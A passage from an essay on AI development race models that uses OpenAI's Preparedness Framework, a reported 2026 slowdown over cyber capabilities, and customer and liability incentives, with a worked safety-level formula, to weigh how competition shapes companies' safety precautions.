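Real companies have far more at stake than £2, and their conduct can illustrate how they respond to competition. It cannot test the race models, because nobody knows what the companies would have done with different rivals. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable AI models, and most such measures are voluntary.

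OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) considers what happens if a rival releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to show this.

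OpenAI says the last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

If every developer followed this rule, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. The danger comes from a developer without such a rule, since one careless release could allow all the others to lower their safeguards towards its level. In the founding model, when a laggard undercuts the leader on safety, the leader also gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. OpenAI's second condition is stricter, but the company itself judges whether it has met that condition.

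OpenAI acted more cautiously later in 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, would have a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* added that OpenAI had not said when its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, would resume.

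OpenAI thus gave up some speed without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is consistent with the race models, in which a team with a large enough lead, or low enough enmity, takes full precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes work on stronger safeguards for monitoring models, containing them and making them behave as their developers intend. It cites as one reason an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company also has a selfish reason to be careful if it expects to be blamed for the next such incident. The delay does not show what OpenAI would do if a rival released a comparable system with weaker safeguards, which is when the clause would apply.

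In January, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. Their statements are harder still to interpret. They suggest a trust problem, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same, because it too gains if its rivals stop. A company's statement would be more convincing if it accepted inspections, or some other commitment with a penalty for breaking it.

### When safety pays

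The race models assume that precautions slow a team down. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies also have reasons to be safe. Customers may avoid unreliable products, courts may make a company pay for the harm it causes, and regulators may punish carelessness. They still expect competition to lead companies to invest too little in safety.

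Developers' recent conduct gives some evidence of these incentives. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI has published a document on how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The companies might have taken some of these precautions anyway, so the evidence does not show how strong the incentives are.

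*To regulate or not* includes a simple version of the reward from customers. In each round, customers may find out that a team is unsafe and refuse to buy its product, so the team loses that round's revenue. The size of this effect depends on the length of the race. The next table gives the setback risk above which always-safe teams tend to displace always-unsafe ones. The values come from the paper's formulas, with a prize of 10,000, revenue of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, and unsafe teams moving 1.5 times as fast.

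| Length of the race | If customers never find out | If they find out half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 64% | 0% |

In the long race, revenue matters more than the prize, and the threat of losing customers is enough to make teams act safely even without any risk of a setback. Han and co-authors find that teams can then be more careful than is good for them. In the short race, the prize is so valuable that losing some customers hardly matters. A developer that expects a decisive breakthrough soon therefore has little reason to fear its customers' disapproval.

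Adding liability to the founding model, a step that is not in the published papers, shows how it could help. Suppose that teams have no information, enmity is 1, and a disaster costs the winner an additional L, as a share of the prize. A cut in safety now adds more to the winner's expected loss, and winning with an unsafe system is worth less. The same balance of gain and loss as before gives a safety level of

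s = μ/n + L/(1 + L), or 1 if that is lower

With two teams and μ = 1, damages worth a quarter of the prize would raise the safety level from 0.5 to 0.7. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A penalty worth 3% of the prize would raise the safety level only to 0.53.

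Liability also works only if the company can still pay and a court can still force it to. If a disaster ruins the developer, further damages add nothing to its loss, so L is effectively zero however large the claims are. These incentives therefore work better for everyday failures than for rare disasters that harm everyone. Customers notice a product that often makes mistakes, but they cannot tell from daily use whether it has a 1% or a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Regulators can act before any harm occurs, for example by delaying a release until the developer has shown that the product is safe. But they then have to judge a risk that nobody has observed, and a national regulator cannot slow developers abroad unless those developers need access to its country's market.

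### Why nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness

Enmity depends on how a team values its own safe victory, a rival's safe victory and a disaster, none of which has happened yet. A researcher could ask executives or officials what risk of disaster they would accept to beat a fully careful rival. They might not know, or they might answer dishonestly to make their government look determined to rivals or their company look responsible to the public.

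A researcher would need many finished races in which the teams' leads were known to measure decisiveness. There is only one race to build the most powerful AI, and it isn't over. Sales figures can show whether a slightly better model wins more customers, but a company that leads the market this year may still lose the race to build the most powerful AI.

Even perfect knowledge of companies' safety levels might not be enough to separate m from enmity, e. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for the safety level of states that know they are equally capable is 2/(me), so a level of 0.4 could mean m = 5 and e = 1, or m = 10 and e = 0.5. The two cases would call for different policies, because better relations could help much more in the first than in the second, where enmity is already half as high. Outsiders also cannot observe companies' safety levels, because published test results do not give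 the probability that a system will cause a disaster.

In the human study, the loser never got any of the prize, and a lead of half a step was always enough to win. Another experiment could vary both enmity and decisiveness. Paying the loser part of the prize whenever the winner avoided a setback would lower enmity, and choosing the winner by a lottery that favoured the player in front would lower decisiveness. The experiment could test whether people become more careful when either one falls, as the models predict, but the levels of enmity and decisiveness among real companies and states would still be unknown.
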